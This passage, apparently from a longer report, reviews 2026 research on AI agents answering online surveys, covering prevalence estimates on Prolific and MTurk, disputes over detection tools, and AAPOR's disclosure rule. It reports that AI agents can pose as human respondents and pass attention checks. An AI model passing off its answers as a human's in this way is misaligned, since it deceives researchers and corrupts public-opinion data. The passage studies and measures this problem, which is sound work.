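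Critics replied that Westwood had shown what an agent can do, but not that many agents are doing it. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish people who use a chatbot to help with their answers, agents that complete a survey once someone gives them the link, and agents that maintain a panel account without human help. They argue that the last kind is much harder to operate, and that nobody has tested whether one could pass a panel's long-term monitoring. *PNAS* rejected the reply. One of its five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

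Estimates of how common such answers are differ widely. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tested respondents on seven platforms and 211 people whom they met in person. On Prolific 6% failed at least one of the most effective tests, and on the platform MTurk 41% did. So did 2.4% of the people known to be human. If the tests catch every agent and misjudge online respondents equally often, the true share on Prolific would be about

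(6 − 2.4) / (100 − 2.4) = 3.7%,

but only 200 people took part there, and the difference from the in-person group was not significant.

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study of 5,200 respondents led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific, found much lower rates. It detected agents in 11% to 16% of responses from MTurk and in 1% or fewer of those from every other provider. The tests that Zhang and colleagues used may also catch humans who look up answers or paste in text, which could explain some of the difference. Prolific paid for Gordon's study and supplied the detection tool. Westwood objects in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* that outsiders cannot verify the results because Prolific hasn't given them access to the tool.

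Gordon and his colleagues consider careless humans the larger problem, and most current evidence supports them. The responses they flagged were of poor quality and looked like those of old-fashioned scripted bots. But when they ran AI agents through the survey, the agents outperformed humans on nearly every measure of quality. That is a bad sign for the future, because an attention check that removes careless people would not remove such agents.

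AI-generated answers could matter more in polls about AI than in other polls. Zhang and colleagues asked their respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Those who failed the tests rated it much more ethical than those who passed (an average of 2.47 versus 1.04), and MTurk's average was far higher than the in-person group's. After the researchers removed the flagged responses, the MTurk and in-person groups no longer differed significantly. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison on a question about extinction.

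The American polls of 2023 are unlikely to include answers from AI agents, since they came before agents that could easily complete a survey. For newer polls, the risk depends largely on the panel's defences. According to *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026), an open letter from Prolific's chief executive, the company introduced a check for AI agents in February 2026 and refunds twice the cost of any agent's response. It also verifies members' identities. Prolific reports 100% accuracy for the agent check, but only from its own internal testing.

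Some researchers deliberately generate answers with AI as a cheap substitute for interviews. In its June code, AAPOR (2026) rules that such answers do not come from "participants" and that anyone who includes them in a study of public opinion must identify them. Pollsters can follow this rule only for the artificial answers they know about.
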